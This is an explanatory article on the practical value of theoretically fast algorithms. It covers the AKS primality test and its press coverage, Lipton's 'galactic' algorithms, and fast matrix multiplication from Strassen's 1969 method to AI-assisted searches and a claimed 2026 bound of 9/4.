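Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena e-mailed a nine-page preprint to fifteen experts on Sunday 4 August 2002. Pomerance, then at Bell Labs, verified it on Monday morning and gave a seminar on it that afternoon. On Thursday Robinson (2002) reported the result in the New York Times article *New Method Said to Solve Key Problem in Math*. Goldwasser told her, "It's the best result I've heard in over 10 years," and Pomerance called the algorithm beautiful. By Friday, Bernstein had shortened the proof to one page. Within ten days, people had downloaded the preprint 300,000 times.

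Robinson also wrote that the algorithm had "no immediate applications", since existing ones were faster and could make the risk of error practically zero. That is still true more than twenty years later. Agrawal told another reporter at the time that the test was slower than the fastest known ones, but that he was pleased that it was completely deterministic.

Bornemann was nevertheless scathing about the article, because it described the new test as working "quickly and definitively". Experts would recognise these words as meaning "in polynomial time" and "deterministically", but other readers would assume that earlier tests were slow or unreliable. Boaz Miller makes the same complaint in his survey of the press coverage. The criticism seems fair for Robinson's opening, though she corrected the impression a few paragraphs later.

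Other journalists did much worse. A columnist in the New York Times Magazine suggested that the algorithm could provide primes large enough for "almost perfect online security". Israel's Haaretz announced that the code would be broken, and had to print a correction by a mathematician. The Wall Street Journal asked whether Agrawal would end the Internet as we know it, and Discover's *Test for Primes Menaces Internet* has the same theme.

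Most of these stories confused testing a number with factoring it. RSA is secure only as long as nobody can find the two secret primes from their product. The AKS test can show that the product is composite, which is already known, but it doesn't find the factors. Miller–Rabin could already show this in the 1970s, and it didn't make RSA less secure.

Experts who accepted the proof correctly were less reliable in predicting how practical the test would become. Bornemann noted that ECPP had also begun as a completely impractical idea, and he confidently expected AKS to improve in the same way. The Prime Pages called it plausible that a variant would soon compete with ECPP. Both forecasts were reasonable at the time, because the constant factor in the running time of AKS had just been reduced two-million-fold in a few months. But ECPP improved as well. In 2003 Jens Franke, Thorsten Kleinjung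 and Tobias Wirth greatly increased the size of the numbers it could handle, and they then worked with François Morain on the version that now holds the records.

### What the theorem achieved

The AKS paper settled a question theorists had worked on for decades. In a 1986 talk, Juris Hartmanis, one of the founders of complexity theory, had described primality as hanging from a cliff above P and gradually losing its grip. Agrawal and his students won the Gödel Prize, a leading award in theoretical computer science, for the paper in 2006.

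Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena proved that their algorithm correctly identifies every number as prime or composite within a known polynomial time bound, whether or not the Riemann hypothesis is true. No combination of earlier tests had this guarantee. For example, running Miller–Rabin and ECPP together settles almost any number of ordinary size in practice, but nobody has proved that ECPP always finishes in polynomial time.

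AKS also removed the randomness from an earlier primality test. In 1999 Agrawal and his former supervisor, Somenath Biswas, devised a randomised test based on the same polynomial congruence. It was an application of a method for checking whether two polynomials are identical without writing them out in full. The test ran in polynomial time but was much slower than Miller–Rabin, so it attracted little attention as a primality test. The 2002 algorithm replaced the random choices with a fixed list of checks, and the accompanying proof shows that no composite number can pass them all.

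Complexity theorists want to know whether some problems can be solved in polynomial time only by making random choices. Primality testing had been one of the best-known problems for which randomness seemed to help, and Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena proved that a polynomial-time test does not need it. Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2004), a series of blog posts, gives this as a reason to count the theorem as a result about complexity as well as a new algorithm.

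## Which record-breaking algorithms are too slow or too complicated to use?

Programmers have run the AKS primality test, if only to measure its speed, but some of Lipton's galactic algorithms would be slower than older methods on every input that anyone could store. His fellow blogger Ken Regan came up with the name because nobody will ever use these algorithms on data found on Earth. Lipton's first example was one of his own, which finds strategies for a game such that no player could gain much by switching. It takes n^(c log n/ε²) steps, where n is the number of strategies and ε is the tolerance. Even if the constant c were 1, a game with ten strategies and a tolerance of 0.1 would take more than 10^200 steps.

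In *Galactic Algorithms*, Lipton gives four reasons to value impractical algorithms. Their techniques may work elsewhere, changes in hardware may make them usable, and other researchers may improve them until they are practical. They may also refute a conjecture that no algorithm could be so fast, which matters even if nobody runs them. Theorists also value a better bound as a target because reaching it usually takes a new idea.

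An algorithm may go unused because its constant factor is enormous, its guaranteed gain is too small to notice, or it is too complicated to program. Better analysis can reduce the constant, and patient programmers can sometimes simplify a complicated method, but increasing the guaranteed gain requires a new theorem.

### Multiplying whole numbers

Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two n-digit numbers take about n^2 steps. Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do fundamentally better. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, proved him wrong. To multiply 47 by 83, long multiplication needs four products of single digits. Karatsuba's method needs three:

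4 × 8 = 32, 7 × 3 = 21 and (4 + 7) × (8 + 3) = 121.

Karatsuba's method finds 47 × 83 from three smaller products: 4 × 8 = 32, 7 × 3 = 21 and (4 + 7) × (8 + 3) = 121. Subtracting the first two from the third gives 68, and the answer is 3,200 + 680 + 21 = 3,901. Longer numbers can be split in half repeatedly and multiplied the same way. Doubling the number of digits then triples the work instead of quadrupling it, so the running time for n-digit numbers grows as n^1.585. The Conversation's *Multiplication of two numbers is easy, right?* puts the saving for thousand-digit numbers at a factor of about 17.

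In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen reduced the bound to n log n log log n. They treated the digits of each number as the coefficients of a polynomial. One can multiply two polynomials by evaluating both at enough points, multiplying the two values at each point and recovering the product's coefficients from the results. For well-chosen points, the fast Fourier transform converts between coefficients and values in about n log n steps. CNRS, the French national research organisation, estimates that a computer doing a billion operations a second would take over thirty years to multiply two numbers of a billion digits each by long multiplication. Schönhage and Strassen's method takes about thirty seconds on a laptop. It is far from galactic, and *integer multiplication in nlogn time* (2019), a post on Lipton's blog, calls it a workhorse of GMP, a widely used library for large numbers.

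Schönhage and Strassen also conjectured that n log n was possible. Harvey and van der Hoeven, in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, proved this almost fifty years later. They convert the problem into Fourier transforms in many dimensions, with every side a power of two, because they can calculate such transforms mostly by additions. A technique they call Gaussian resampling changes the sides to these convenient lengths. (Nobody has proved that n log n is the limit. According to *Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points* (2026), there is no known non-trivial lower bound that holds in general.)

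The proof uses 1,729 dimensions, and its estimates apply only to numbers with at least

2^(1729^12) bits.

Harvey and van der Hoeven's proof for their multiplication method starts to work only for numbers with about 2^(7 × 10^38) bits. Writing down that bit count would take some 2 × 10^38 decimal digits. By comparison, the observable universe contains only about 2^270 particles. The method could become faster than existing ones at a much smaller size. ScienceAlert reports that when asked how big the numbers must be for this to happen, Harvey and van der Hoeven answered "We have no idea". The Wikipedia article *Galactic algorithm* quotes their hope that refinements might make the method practical for numbers with "merely billions or trillions of digits".

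Even then the gain would be modest, because the new bound removes only a factor of log log n. A billion-digit number has about 3.3 billion bits, for which log₂ log₂ n is about 5. At that size, the new method would be about five times faster if both methods had the same constant, but slower if its constant were more than five times as large. At a billion billion digits the factor rises only to about 6, so larger inputs wouldn't help much.

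### Enormous constants

A graph is a set of points with edges joining some of them. One graph is a minor of another if we can produce it by deleting points and edges and by shrinking edges until their ends merge. Some families of graphs contain every minor of their members. For example, the planar graphs, which can be drawn without edges crossing, are such a family. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved that each of these families has a finite list of forbidden minors, and that a graph belongs to the family exactly when it contains none of them. They also found a polynomial-time algorithm that checks whether a graph contains a fixed minor. Together, these results show that every such family has a polynomial-time membership test.

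Robertson and Seymour's algorithm looks for a point that it can delete without changing the answer. Every graph above a certain level of complexity contains such a point, but that threshold is enormous, and below it the algorithm relies on a search whose running time grows extremely fast with the threshold. According to *Galactic algorithm*, the constant for a minor with only four points exceeds a tower of 65,536 twos, 2^(2^(2^…)). A tower of five twos has 19,729 digits. David Johnson, a theorist who spent much of his career testing algorithms on real data, said that for any graph that fits into the known universe, he would prefer a running time of n^70 to a constant time if the constant were one of Robertson and Seymour's. For a graph with 100 points, n^70 is 10^140.

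A second obstacle is that the proof shows a finite list exists but gives no general way to find it. A family of graphs can therefore have a polynomial-time test that nobody can write down. For planar graphs the list has only two members, and programs test for planarity with linear-time methods designed for that purpose.

The constant is less extreme in sorting networks, which are fixed patterns of comparisons suited to hardware. Each comparison swaps two items if they are in the wrong order. Comparisons of separate pairs can happen at once, so designers try to minimise the number of rounds. Ken Batcher's 1968 network repeatedly merges sorted lists and needs k(k + 1)/2 rounds for 2^k items, or 210 rounds for about a million items.

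Miklós Ajtai, János Komlós and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1983 that a sorting network can sort n items in a constant times log n rounds, which is the best possible growth. Each stage of their network uses a fixed number of rounds to move nearly all the small items to one side and nearly all the large ones to the other, and later stages send the misplaced items back. Keeping the misplaced fraction small enough takes many comparisons per item, which makes the constant large.

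If the new network needs ck rounds, it beats Batcher's when ck < k(k + 1)/2, or k > 2c − 1. The crossover is therefore at

n = 2^(2c − 1).

The network would win on a million items only if c were below 10.5. A constant of 100 would put the crossover at 2^199, or about 8 × 10^59 items, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. The crossover grows exponentially with c, so a tenfold reduction in the constant could make a galactic network useful. Lipton still listed the network as galactic in 2010, 27 years after its discovery.

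### A gain too small to notice

For the travelling salesman problem, theorists look for polynomial-time methods that always come close to the shortest tour. In 1976 Nicos Christofides found one whose tours are never more than 50 per cent longer than the shortest, provided that a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct route. His method first builds the shortest tree connecting all the cities, which can't be longer than the best tour. It then pairs up the cities that have an odd number of links and joins each pair, choosing the pairs that add the least total length. These new links add at most half the length of the best tour. The result contains a round trip through every city, and skipping repeat visits never makes it longer.

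Nobody improved on the 50 per cent for more than forty years, until Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan did so in 2020 by choosing the tree at random from a distribution based on the solution of a linear program. They proved that the extra links then add slightly less length on average. The proven improvement is on the order of 10^−36 of the best tour's length. If the best tour were 40,000 kilometres long, the guaranteed maximum would fall from 60,000 kilometres by far less than the width of a proton.

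A faster computer or larger inputs would not make this guarantee more useful. The theorem alone also gives planners no reason to switch methods, because other methods usually find much better tours, although nobody has proved that they always do. The theorem mattered because many people had begun to suspect that 50 per cent was the limit, which fits Lipton's fourth reason almost perfectly. The random choice of tree may also work better than its proof guarantees, but experiments would have to show that.

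### Maximum flow

Bernard Chazelle's 1991 method for cutting a polygon into triangles takes linear time, the best possible. *Galactic algorithm* quotes a 2003 paper whose authors knew of no practical implementation, because the method is so hard to program. Programmers use much simpler methods that are nearly as fast in theory. It is also unclear whether a more important result, the first almost-linear-time algorithm for maximum flow, is too complicated to use.

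The maximum-flow problem asks how much can travel from one point of a network to another when each link has a limited capacity. In minimum-cost flow, each link also has a price, and the aim is to deliver given amounts as cheaply as possible. In 2022 Li Chen, Rasmus Kyng and four colleagues solved both problems in

m^(1+o(1)) log U log C

steps, where m is the number of links, U the largest capacity, C the largest cost, and o(1) an amount that shrinks towards zero as m grows.

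Their algorithm descends from Karmarkar's. A barrier keeps the flow on each link away from zero and from the link's capacity, and each step sends a little flow round a cycle, which changes the cost without changing the amount delivered. Finding a good cycle quickly is hard because a network can have exponentially many. Chen and colleagues use spanning trees, which connect every point without containing a cycle. Adding one link to such a tree creates exactly one cycle, so each tree gives only about m cycles to check. They proved that if the trees roughly preserve distances, at least one of these cycles is likely to be good enough. But the distances change as the flow changes, and most of the algorithm is devoted to keeping the trees up to date.

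Kavi (2024), in *Partial Implementation of Max Flow and Min Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time*, a Harvard undergraduate thesis, made the first attempt to program it. His plan is a nested list of about thirty components. He completed several, including one type of spanning tree, but left out others and used a standard optimisation routine in place of the algorithm's own interior-point method. He also worked out what the o(1) hides. The bound is m multiplied by

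exp(K (ln m)^(7/8) ln ln m)

for some constant K. If K were 1, the extra factor for a network with ten billion links would be about 1.6 × 10^21. By Kavi's calculation, the new bound would fall permanently below m^3, his bound for the textbook Edmonds–Karp algorithm, only above about 10^13,154,921 links. These are worst-case bounds, so they don't predict the running time of a program, but they show how little "almost linear" promises at ordinary sizes.

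Simpler proofs have not solved this problem. *A Simpler and Faster Min-Cost Flow Solver via Min-Ratio Cycles* (Kyng, Meierhans and colleagues, 2026) replaces much of the machinery of a later version with an existing data structure for distances. The new method also handles networks that gain links over time, but its extra factor contains the exponent 20/21 instead of 7/8. With a constant of 1, that factor would be about 10^27 for ten billion links.

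A program that gives up the guarantee has done better. In *A Practical Combinatorial Interior Point Method for Minimum-Cost Flow*, Schätzle, Meierhans and colleagues (2026) considered a faithful implementation hopeless. They still improved the flow one cycle at a time, but replaced the elaborate collection of trees with a single tree of shortest paths, which the program repairs as it goes. They also estimated the benefit of each step more accurately, which allowed much longer steps. Karmarkar's successors had made interior-point methods practical in much the same way.

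Schätzle and colleagues compared their program with the two best minimum-cost flow codes in LEMON, an open-source library. One is a version of the simplex method for networks, and the other uses cost scaling. They measured how running time grew with m on twelve families of test networks.

| Result for the new program | Number of families | Growth, new program against LEMON |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly slower growth in running time | 1 | m^1.04 against m^1.48 |
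| Slightly slower growth | 1 | |
| Similar growth | 5 | |
| Faster growth | 2 | m^1.41 against m^1.23; m^1.42 against m^1.27 |
| Too erratic to judge | 1 | |
| Returned a flow that was not the cheapest | 2 | |

The new program's clear success was on wide grids. With ten times as many links, its running time grew about 11-fold and LEMON's about 30-fold, and on the largest grids it consistently took less time than cost scaling. In a separate test on networks derived from a three-dimensional model of a rabbit, the new program solved the largest network, while cost scaling failed to finish within 48 hours. LEMON's simplex code solved it faster than the new program did.

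On most families the new program's constant is still larger than LEMON's, as expected of a first attempt. The test also slightly favored the new program. Each time comes from a single run, and the plotted times assume that the user already knows how much numerical precision the problem needs. Two of the program's developers, Kyng and Maximilian Probst Gutenberg, also helped discover the 2022 algorithm, so an independent test would be useful.

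These results support the theorem's idea more than its algorithm, because the shortcuts remove the structures that the almost-linear bound depends on. But the experiment has already led to new theory. Schätzle and colleagues noticed that shortest-path trees worked surprisingly well and told another group, which proved that such trees roughly preserve distances on slightly perturbed networks.

### The shortest-path algorithm of 2025

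Dijkstra's algorithm settles the points of a network in order of their distance from the start, so it also sorts them. Sorting n numbers by comparing them takes on the order of n log n steps, but the user wants only the distances. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (Gholami and Hajiaghayi, 2026) gives the example of a star, in which a central point links directly to every other point. Reading the link lengths gives every distance from the centre, and sorting them would be extra work.

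In *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths*, Duan, Mao and colleagues (2025) showed how to avoid the full sort when links may be one-way. Their method divides the points into groups by distance, then divides each group again without first sorting the points inside it. Each group may need a long list of starting points, so before dividing further, the method updates distances along the links for a few rounds. This settles the points that are only a few links away, and the list keeps only the starting points that still lead to many others.

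On sparse networks, the new bound is lower than Dijkstra's by a factor of the cube root of log n, or about 2.9 for a network of 34 million points. Even with the same constant factor as Dijkstra's, the new method would be less than three times as fast on such a network. Castro and colleagues found Dijkstra's algorithm three to four times faster in their tests, and estimated that the new method's constant factor was about ten times as large on US road maps. On the map of the whole country, with 23 million points, the new method took 19 seconds and Dijkstra's took 4.

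That version left out a step that the theorem requires when some points in a network have many links. The step splits those points until none has more than two outgoing links. When Castro and colleagues included it, the running time on a random network with about 8 million points rose from 15 seconds to 183. They also found an error in the published description that could make the method process the same points twice. Duan and colleagues confirmed the error and the proposed correction.

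Valko, Paranjpe and Marx Gómez (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of BMSSP and Dijkstra's Algorithm for the Lightning Network*, tested the method on a real routing problem. The Lightning Network carries Bitcoin payments through chains of users, and its software uses variants of Dijkstra's algorithm to find cheap routes. Valko and colleagues wrote both algorithms in Rust and ran them from 100 starting points on each of five snapshots of the network, taken between 2019 and 2023. The snapshots had between 4,287 and 15,648 points. The new method was slower on all five, taking nearly twice as long as Dijkstra's even in the best case. Castro and colleagues had cited an earlier version under the title *Outperforming Dijkstra on Sparse Graphs*.

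Valko and colleagues point out that programmers have been tuning Dijkstra's algorithm for decades, while the new algorithm is very recent. That is a fair reason to expect better implementations of it. However, the limit of 2.9 comes from the bounds, so tuning can't raise it unless the new algorithm's constant becomes smaller than Dijkstra's.

Theorists have meanwhile found better bounds. *A Faster Undirected Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (2026) improves on a 2023 method for networks in which every link works in both directions, and Gholami and Hajiaghayi improve on it much more for the same networks. The table shows the factor each bound gives for a sparse network of 2^25 (about 34 million) points, ignoring constants.

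| Algorithm | Links | Factor in the bound | Value at 2^25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra | one-way or two-way | log n | 25 |
| 2023 method | two-way only | (log n · log log n)^(1/2) | 10.8 |
| Duan and colleagues | one-way or two-way | (log n)^(2/3) | 8.5 |
| *A Faster Undirected Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* | two-way only | (log n)^(1/2) · (log log n · log log log n)^(1/4) | 9.0 |
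| Gholami and Hajiaghayi | two-way only | log log log n | 2.2 |

The last bound would allow a much larger gain than the 2025 one, but the main construction in its proof requires the number of points to exceed the 64th power of its logarithm, which first happens at around 2^589, or 10^177, points. Gholami and Hajiaghayi treat any smaller network as having constant size and handle it with a direct search.

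## How much has fast matrix multiplication changed practice?

Lipton's 2010 list of galactic algorithms also included two methods of multiplying matrices, Volker Strassen's and a later one by Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd. He was right to include the later method, but programmers do use Strassen's. On well-tuned systems, it rarely saves more than 10 or 20 per cent of the time.

The textbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices A and B finds each entry of the product by multiplying the numbers in a row of A by the matching numbers in a column of B and adding the results. This takes n multiplications for each of the n^2 entries, or n^3 in all. Weather forecasts and neural networks depend so heavily on matrix multiplication that even a small speedup is worth having.

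### Seven multiplications instead of eight

For 2 × 2 matrices, the textbook method needs eight multiplications. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), Strassen reportedly set out to prove that nobody could manage with fewer, and discovered a way to do it with seven. His method, published in 1969, computes

m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)

m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁

m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)

m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)

m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

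m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)

m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

and combines them into the four entries of the product:

c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇

c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅

c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄

c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆.

If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the seven products are 65, 35, −2, 8, 24, 22 and −30. Then c₁₁ = 65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19, which agrees with the textbook calculation 1 × 5 + 2 × 7.

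These formulas aren't worth using on single numbers, because they save one multiplication but raise the number of additions and subtractions from 4 to 18. But the a's and b's can also be matrices. If two large matrices are cut into quarters, the formulas give their product from seven products of half-sized blocks. This works because the formulas never swap the order of an a and a b, and for matrices XY and YX are usually different. Each block product can be computed the same way. Doubling n therefore multiplies the work by about seven instead of eight, and the running time grows as n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.807.

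After k levels of this recursion, with the textbook method for the remaining blocks, the total number of operations is

2n^3(7/8)^k + 5n^2(7/4)^k − 6n^2.

The table applies the formula to matrices with 1,024 rows.

| Levels of recursion | Size of smallest blocks | Multiplications (millions) | All operations (millions) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 1,074 | 2,146 | none |
| 1 | 512 | 940 | 1,882 | 12% |
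| 2 | 256 | 822 | 1,654 | 23% |
| 3 | 128 | 719 | 1,460 | 32% |
| 7 | 8 | 422 | 1,101 | 49% |
| 10 | 1 | 282 | 1,971 | 8% |

Stopping the recursion at 8 × 8 blocks minimizes the operation count. If the recursion continues down to single numbers, the extra additions cancel nearly all of the saving, and the crossover at about 654 rows given earlier is for that version. A program that uses a single level of recursion and then switches to the textbook method needs fewer operations than the textbook method alone when n is above 15.

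### Two conflicting reports of the crossover

Readers of *Galactic Algorithms* disagreed by a factor of thousands about when Strassen's method becomes worthwhile. One pointed out that well-written standard code makes much better use of a modern processor, and estimated its advantage at a factor of ten. By the crossover formula, Strassen's method is then faster only for n-by-n matrices with n above 10^(1/0.1926), or about 155,000. At 8 bytes a number, one matrix of that size takes 193 gigabytes.

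The computer scientist Michael Mitzenmacher replied that his students program Strassen's method every year, on whatever machine they like. They find that it is generally best to switch to the standard method when the matrices are down to tens of rows, and that Strassen's is clearly faster for matrices with a few hundred rows.

The two were comparing the fast method with different programs. Mitzenmacher's students wrote the standard method as three simple loops. Another commenter cited a test in which tuned library code ran 38 times faster than such loops, so a program can easily beat them and still be far slower than the library. Mitzenmacher accepted this, but said he still wouldn't call the fast method galactic.

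The figure of 155,000 is also too pessimistic. It assumes that a Strassen program runs ten times slower throughout. A sensible program does one or two levels of recursion and passes the remaining blocks to the tuned library, so only the extra additions are at a disadvantage. The same discussion quotes a 2010 study, attributed by one participant to D'Alberto and Nicolau, that tested this approach against highly optimised code. Even a single level often didn't help until matrices had more than 1,000 rows, and at several thousand rows the gain was typically 10 per cent or less.

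### What limits the gain on current hardware

Additions take more time than one would expect from their number, because fetching data from main memory takes a couple of hundred clock cycles by Red Hat's estimate. Tuned multiplication code loads a block into the processor's fast cache and uses each number in it many times, while adding two matrices uses each number only once.

The table gives a rough estimate of how much this matters on graphics processors, using the peak speeds of two Nvidia chips, the V100 of 2017 and the more recent H100. For 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, one level of Strassen's method avoids an eighth of the multiplication work but adds or subtracts 4,096 × 4,096 blocks 18 times. Each time, the processor must read two blocks and write one.

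| | V100, 4-byte numbers | H100, 2-byte numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard multiplication | 70 ms | 1.1 ms |
| Time saved on multiplication | 8.8 ms | 0.14 ms |
| Time to move data for the additions | 4.0 ms | 0.54 ms |

On the V100 this leaves a gain of about 7 per cent, but on the H100 the additions take almost four times as long as the work they save, and the method would start to save time only at about 32,000 rows. The newer chip has circuits that multiply small blocks by the standard method, and their speed has grown much faster than that of memory. Real programs fall short of both peaks, so the figures are only a guide.

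Programmers can avoid some of the memory traffic by doing the additions while the blocks are being loaded for multiplication. Jianyu Huang, Chenhan Yu and Robert van de Geijn did this on a V100 and reported in 2020 that one level of recursion was up to 1.11 times as fast as Nvidia's own library, overtaking it at 1,536 rows. Two levels were up to 1.19 times as fast, overtaking it at 7,680 rows. If the additions took no time, the limits would be 8/7 (about 1.14) and 64/49 (about 1.31), so the one-level result leaves little room for improvement.

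Rounding errors are another reason for caution. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and take a₁₁ = 1, a₁₂ = 0, b₁₂ = 2 and b₂₂ = 10,000. The textbook method gets c₁₂ = 1 × 2 + 0 × 10,000 = 2. Strassen's method computes a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) = −9,998, which rounds to −10,000, then adds (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ = 10,000 and gets 0. Such errors are small compared with the largest numbers in the matrices, which is often good enough, but they can make small entries in the product completely wrong. The number formats used for neural networks keep only a few digits, which makes the problem worse.

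IBM's ESSL library therefore offers Strassen's method as a separate routine that users have to choose. The method is better suited to software for exact arithmetic, which involves no rounding. FLINT, a library for number theory, uses it for large matrices of integers, and M4RI uses it for matrices of zeros and ones.

### The exponent since 1969

Theorists write ω for the lowest exponent that algorithms can reach or approach. It can't be below 2, because the product has n^2 entries to write down. Strassen's method shows that ω is at most 2.807.

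Strassen's laser method lowered the bound on ω to 2.479 in 1987. It starts with a short calculation that yields several small matrix products together. The calculation doesn't give them separately, because they share some variables. The method combines a huge number of copies of this collection and sets variables to zero until the remaining products no longer share any. If enough products remain, each takes few multiplications on average, and a theorem of Arnold Schönhage converts this into a bound on ω. Coppersmith and Winograd used a better collection in 1990 to reach 2.376.

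Every record for more than three decades came from a closer analysis of Coppersmith and Winograd's collection. *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication* (2020) lowered the bound from 2.37287 to 2.37286. In *Faster Matrix Multiplication via Asymmetric Hashing* (2022), Duan, Wu and Zhou noticed that earlier analyses had thrown away products that only appeared to overlap. Vassilevska Williams, Xu and colleagues recovered more of these in *New Bounds for Matrix Multiplication* (2023), as did Alman, Duan and colleagues in *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication* (2024). The final step of such a proof is a large numerical optimisation, and Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues found a better solution to it in August in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026). They did this partly with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind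 system that uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best.

The last column of the table shows how much each new exponent would reduce the work for matrices with a million rows if the constant factor stayed the same.

| Year | Bound on ω | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.807 | 14 times (from n^3) |
| 1987 | 2.479 | 93 times |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | 4.2 times |
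| 2020 | 2.37286 | 3.6% |
| 2022 | 2.371866 | 1.4% |
| 2023 | 2.371552 | 0.4% |
| 2024 | 2.371339 | 0.3% |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | 0.2% |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 5.3 times |

In October 2026 OpenAI released proofs, written by an AI model, that lowered the bound to 9/4. In *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, Li (2026) traces the advance to a way of keeping overlapping products that the laser method has to discard. Applied to Strassen's 1987 collection, this technique alone gives 2.322, which would have been a record at any time in the following 39 years. OpenAI instead applied it to polynomial multiplication. In *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) simplified the proof, extended it to every number system that allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and supplied a version that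 a computer can check. The upper bound therefore looks secure.

A second OpenAI preprint, dated 24 November, claims that 9/4 is also the lowest possible exponent. According to the Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), this means any exact method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions, not counting additions. The computer-checked version covers only methods without division. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports a contradictory claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that ω is 2. In early December, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, independent specialists had not yet verified OpenAI's argument.

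### Why nobody runs the later methods

The laser method reaches its exponent only in the limit, as the number of copies grows, and researchers who use it do not write out a program for matrices of a given size. Renfei Zhou, who worked on several of the recent records, has said that they only analyse the method and never run it on a computer. OpenAI's first proof of the 9/4 bound didn't construct an algorithm either. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's October results, notes that the proof gives "no competitive finite matrix size".

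Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, has since constructed one. Its basic step is a cheap way of multiplying a polynomial A by several others. Suppose that A and P₁, P₂, …, P₁₀ have three coefficients each. Instead of the ten products AP₁, …, AP₁₀, compute the nine products

A(P₁ − zP₂), A(P₂ − zP₃), …, A(P₉ − zP₁₀).

If we multiply the second by z, the third by z^2 and so on, and add them all, everything cancels except AP₁ − z^9AP₁₀. AP₁ has no power above z^4 and z^9AP₁₀ has none below z^9, so we can read off AP₁ and then work out the other products one after another. The gap between the two terms also has room for the middle coefficients of an eleventh product.

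Nine multiplications thus replace nearly eleven, but polynomials such as P₁ − zP₂ have four coefficients instead of three, which cancels the gain. Pass gets a net gain from the step by applying it to polynomials in many variables, over many rounds, until it yields a formula like Strassen's for enormous blocks. He calls the resulting algorithm "galactic" because of its enormous constants.

No known formula for small blocks comes close to such exponents. A formula that multiplies v × v blocks with r multiplications gives an exponent of log_v r. To reach 9/4, a formula for 4 × 4 blocks would have to use at most 22 multiplications, and the best known formulas use 47 or 48.

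### Small formulas found by computer

Formulas for small blocks are the ones that programmers might use, and computers have become good at finding them. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor searched for them by playing a game in which each move adds one multiplication to the formula and the goal is to finish in as few moves as possible. For 4 × 4 matrices it found a formula with 47 multiplications, while using Strassen's formula twice takes 49. The new formula works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, so it cannot be used for ordinary numbers. AlphaTensor also cut the count for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 to 96, and within days Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced it to 95.

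In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a formula with 48 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers. Waksman had published a method with 46 in 1970, so some press reports were wrong to call AlphaEvolve's formula the first improvement in 56 years. Unlike AlphaEvolve's formula, Waksman's method can't be applied to blocks, because it assumes that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. AlphaEvolve's formula uses complex coefficients, which would make it wasteful for matrices of real numbers, but within weeks Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a version that also uses 48 multiplications and has no complex coefficients.

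| Blocks | Numbers | Textbook count | Best count in 2021 | Best count by mid-2025 | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | any | 27 | 23 | 23 | 2.854 |
| 4 × 4 | modulo 2 | 64 | 49 | 47 | 2.777 |
| 4 × 4 | complex | 64 | 49 | 48 | 2.792 |
| 5 × 5 | any | 125 | 98 | 93 | 2.816 |

Only the 4 × 4 formulas have a lower exponent than Strassen's. Moosbauer and Michael Poole set the 5 × 5 record for general use with the technique that Kauers and Moosbauer had used to improve on AlphaTensor. It starts from a correct formula and makes random changes that keep it correct. For example, if a formula contains the products xy and xz, it can replace xy with x(y + z) and subtract xz wherever xy was used. Occasionally such a change, called a flip, leaves a product that is zero or that can merge with another, which shortens the formula.

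This search needs no neural network and has been productive. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) lowered the number of multiplications for about thirty sizes, and *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) found versions of known formulas with simpler coefficients, some using only −1, 0 and 1. For 3 × 3 matrices, no one has found a formula with fewer than the 23 multiplications in the one Julian Laderman published in 1976. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) presents many other formulas that also use 23. People have instead reduced the number of additions, most recently in *A 58-Addition, Rank-23 Scheme for General 3x3 Matrix Multiplication* (2025), which uses two fewer than the record from a few months earlier. Additions take enough time on current hardware that reducing them may be more useful than reducing multiplications.

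The practical gains have been small. Going from 49 multiplications to 48 saves 2 per cent of the block products for every two levels of recursion, and programs seldom use more than two levels. DeepMind also used AlphaTensor to search for formulas that run quickly on particular chips, and reported that the resulting formulas multiplied large matrices 10 to 20 per cent faster than commonly used methods on a V100 and on one of Google's own processors. Huang, Yu and van de Geijn had already obtained a similar speedup on the V100 with Strassen's 1969 formula.

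### Faster code for the standard method

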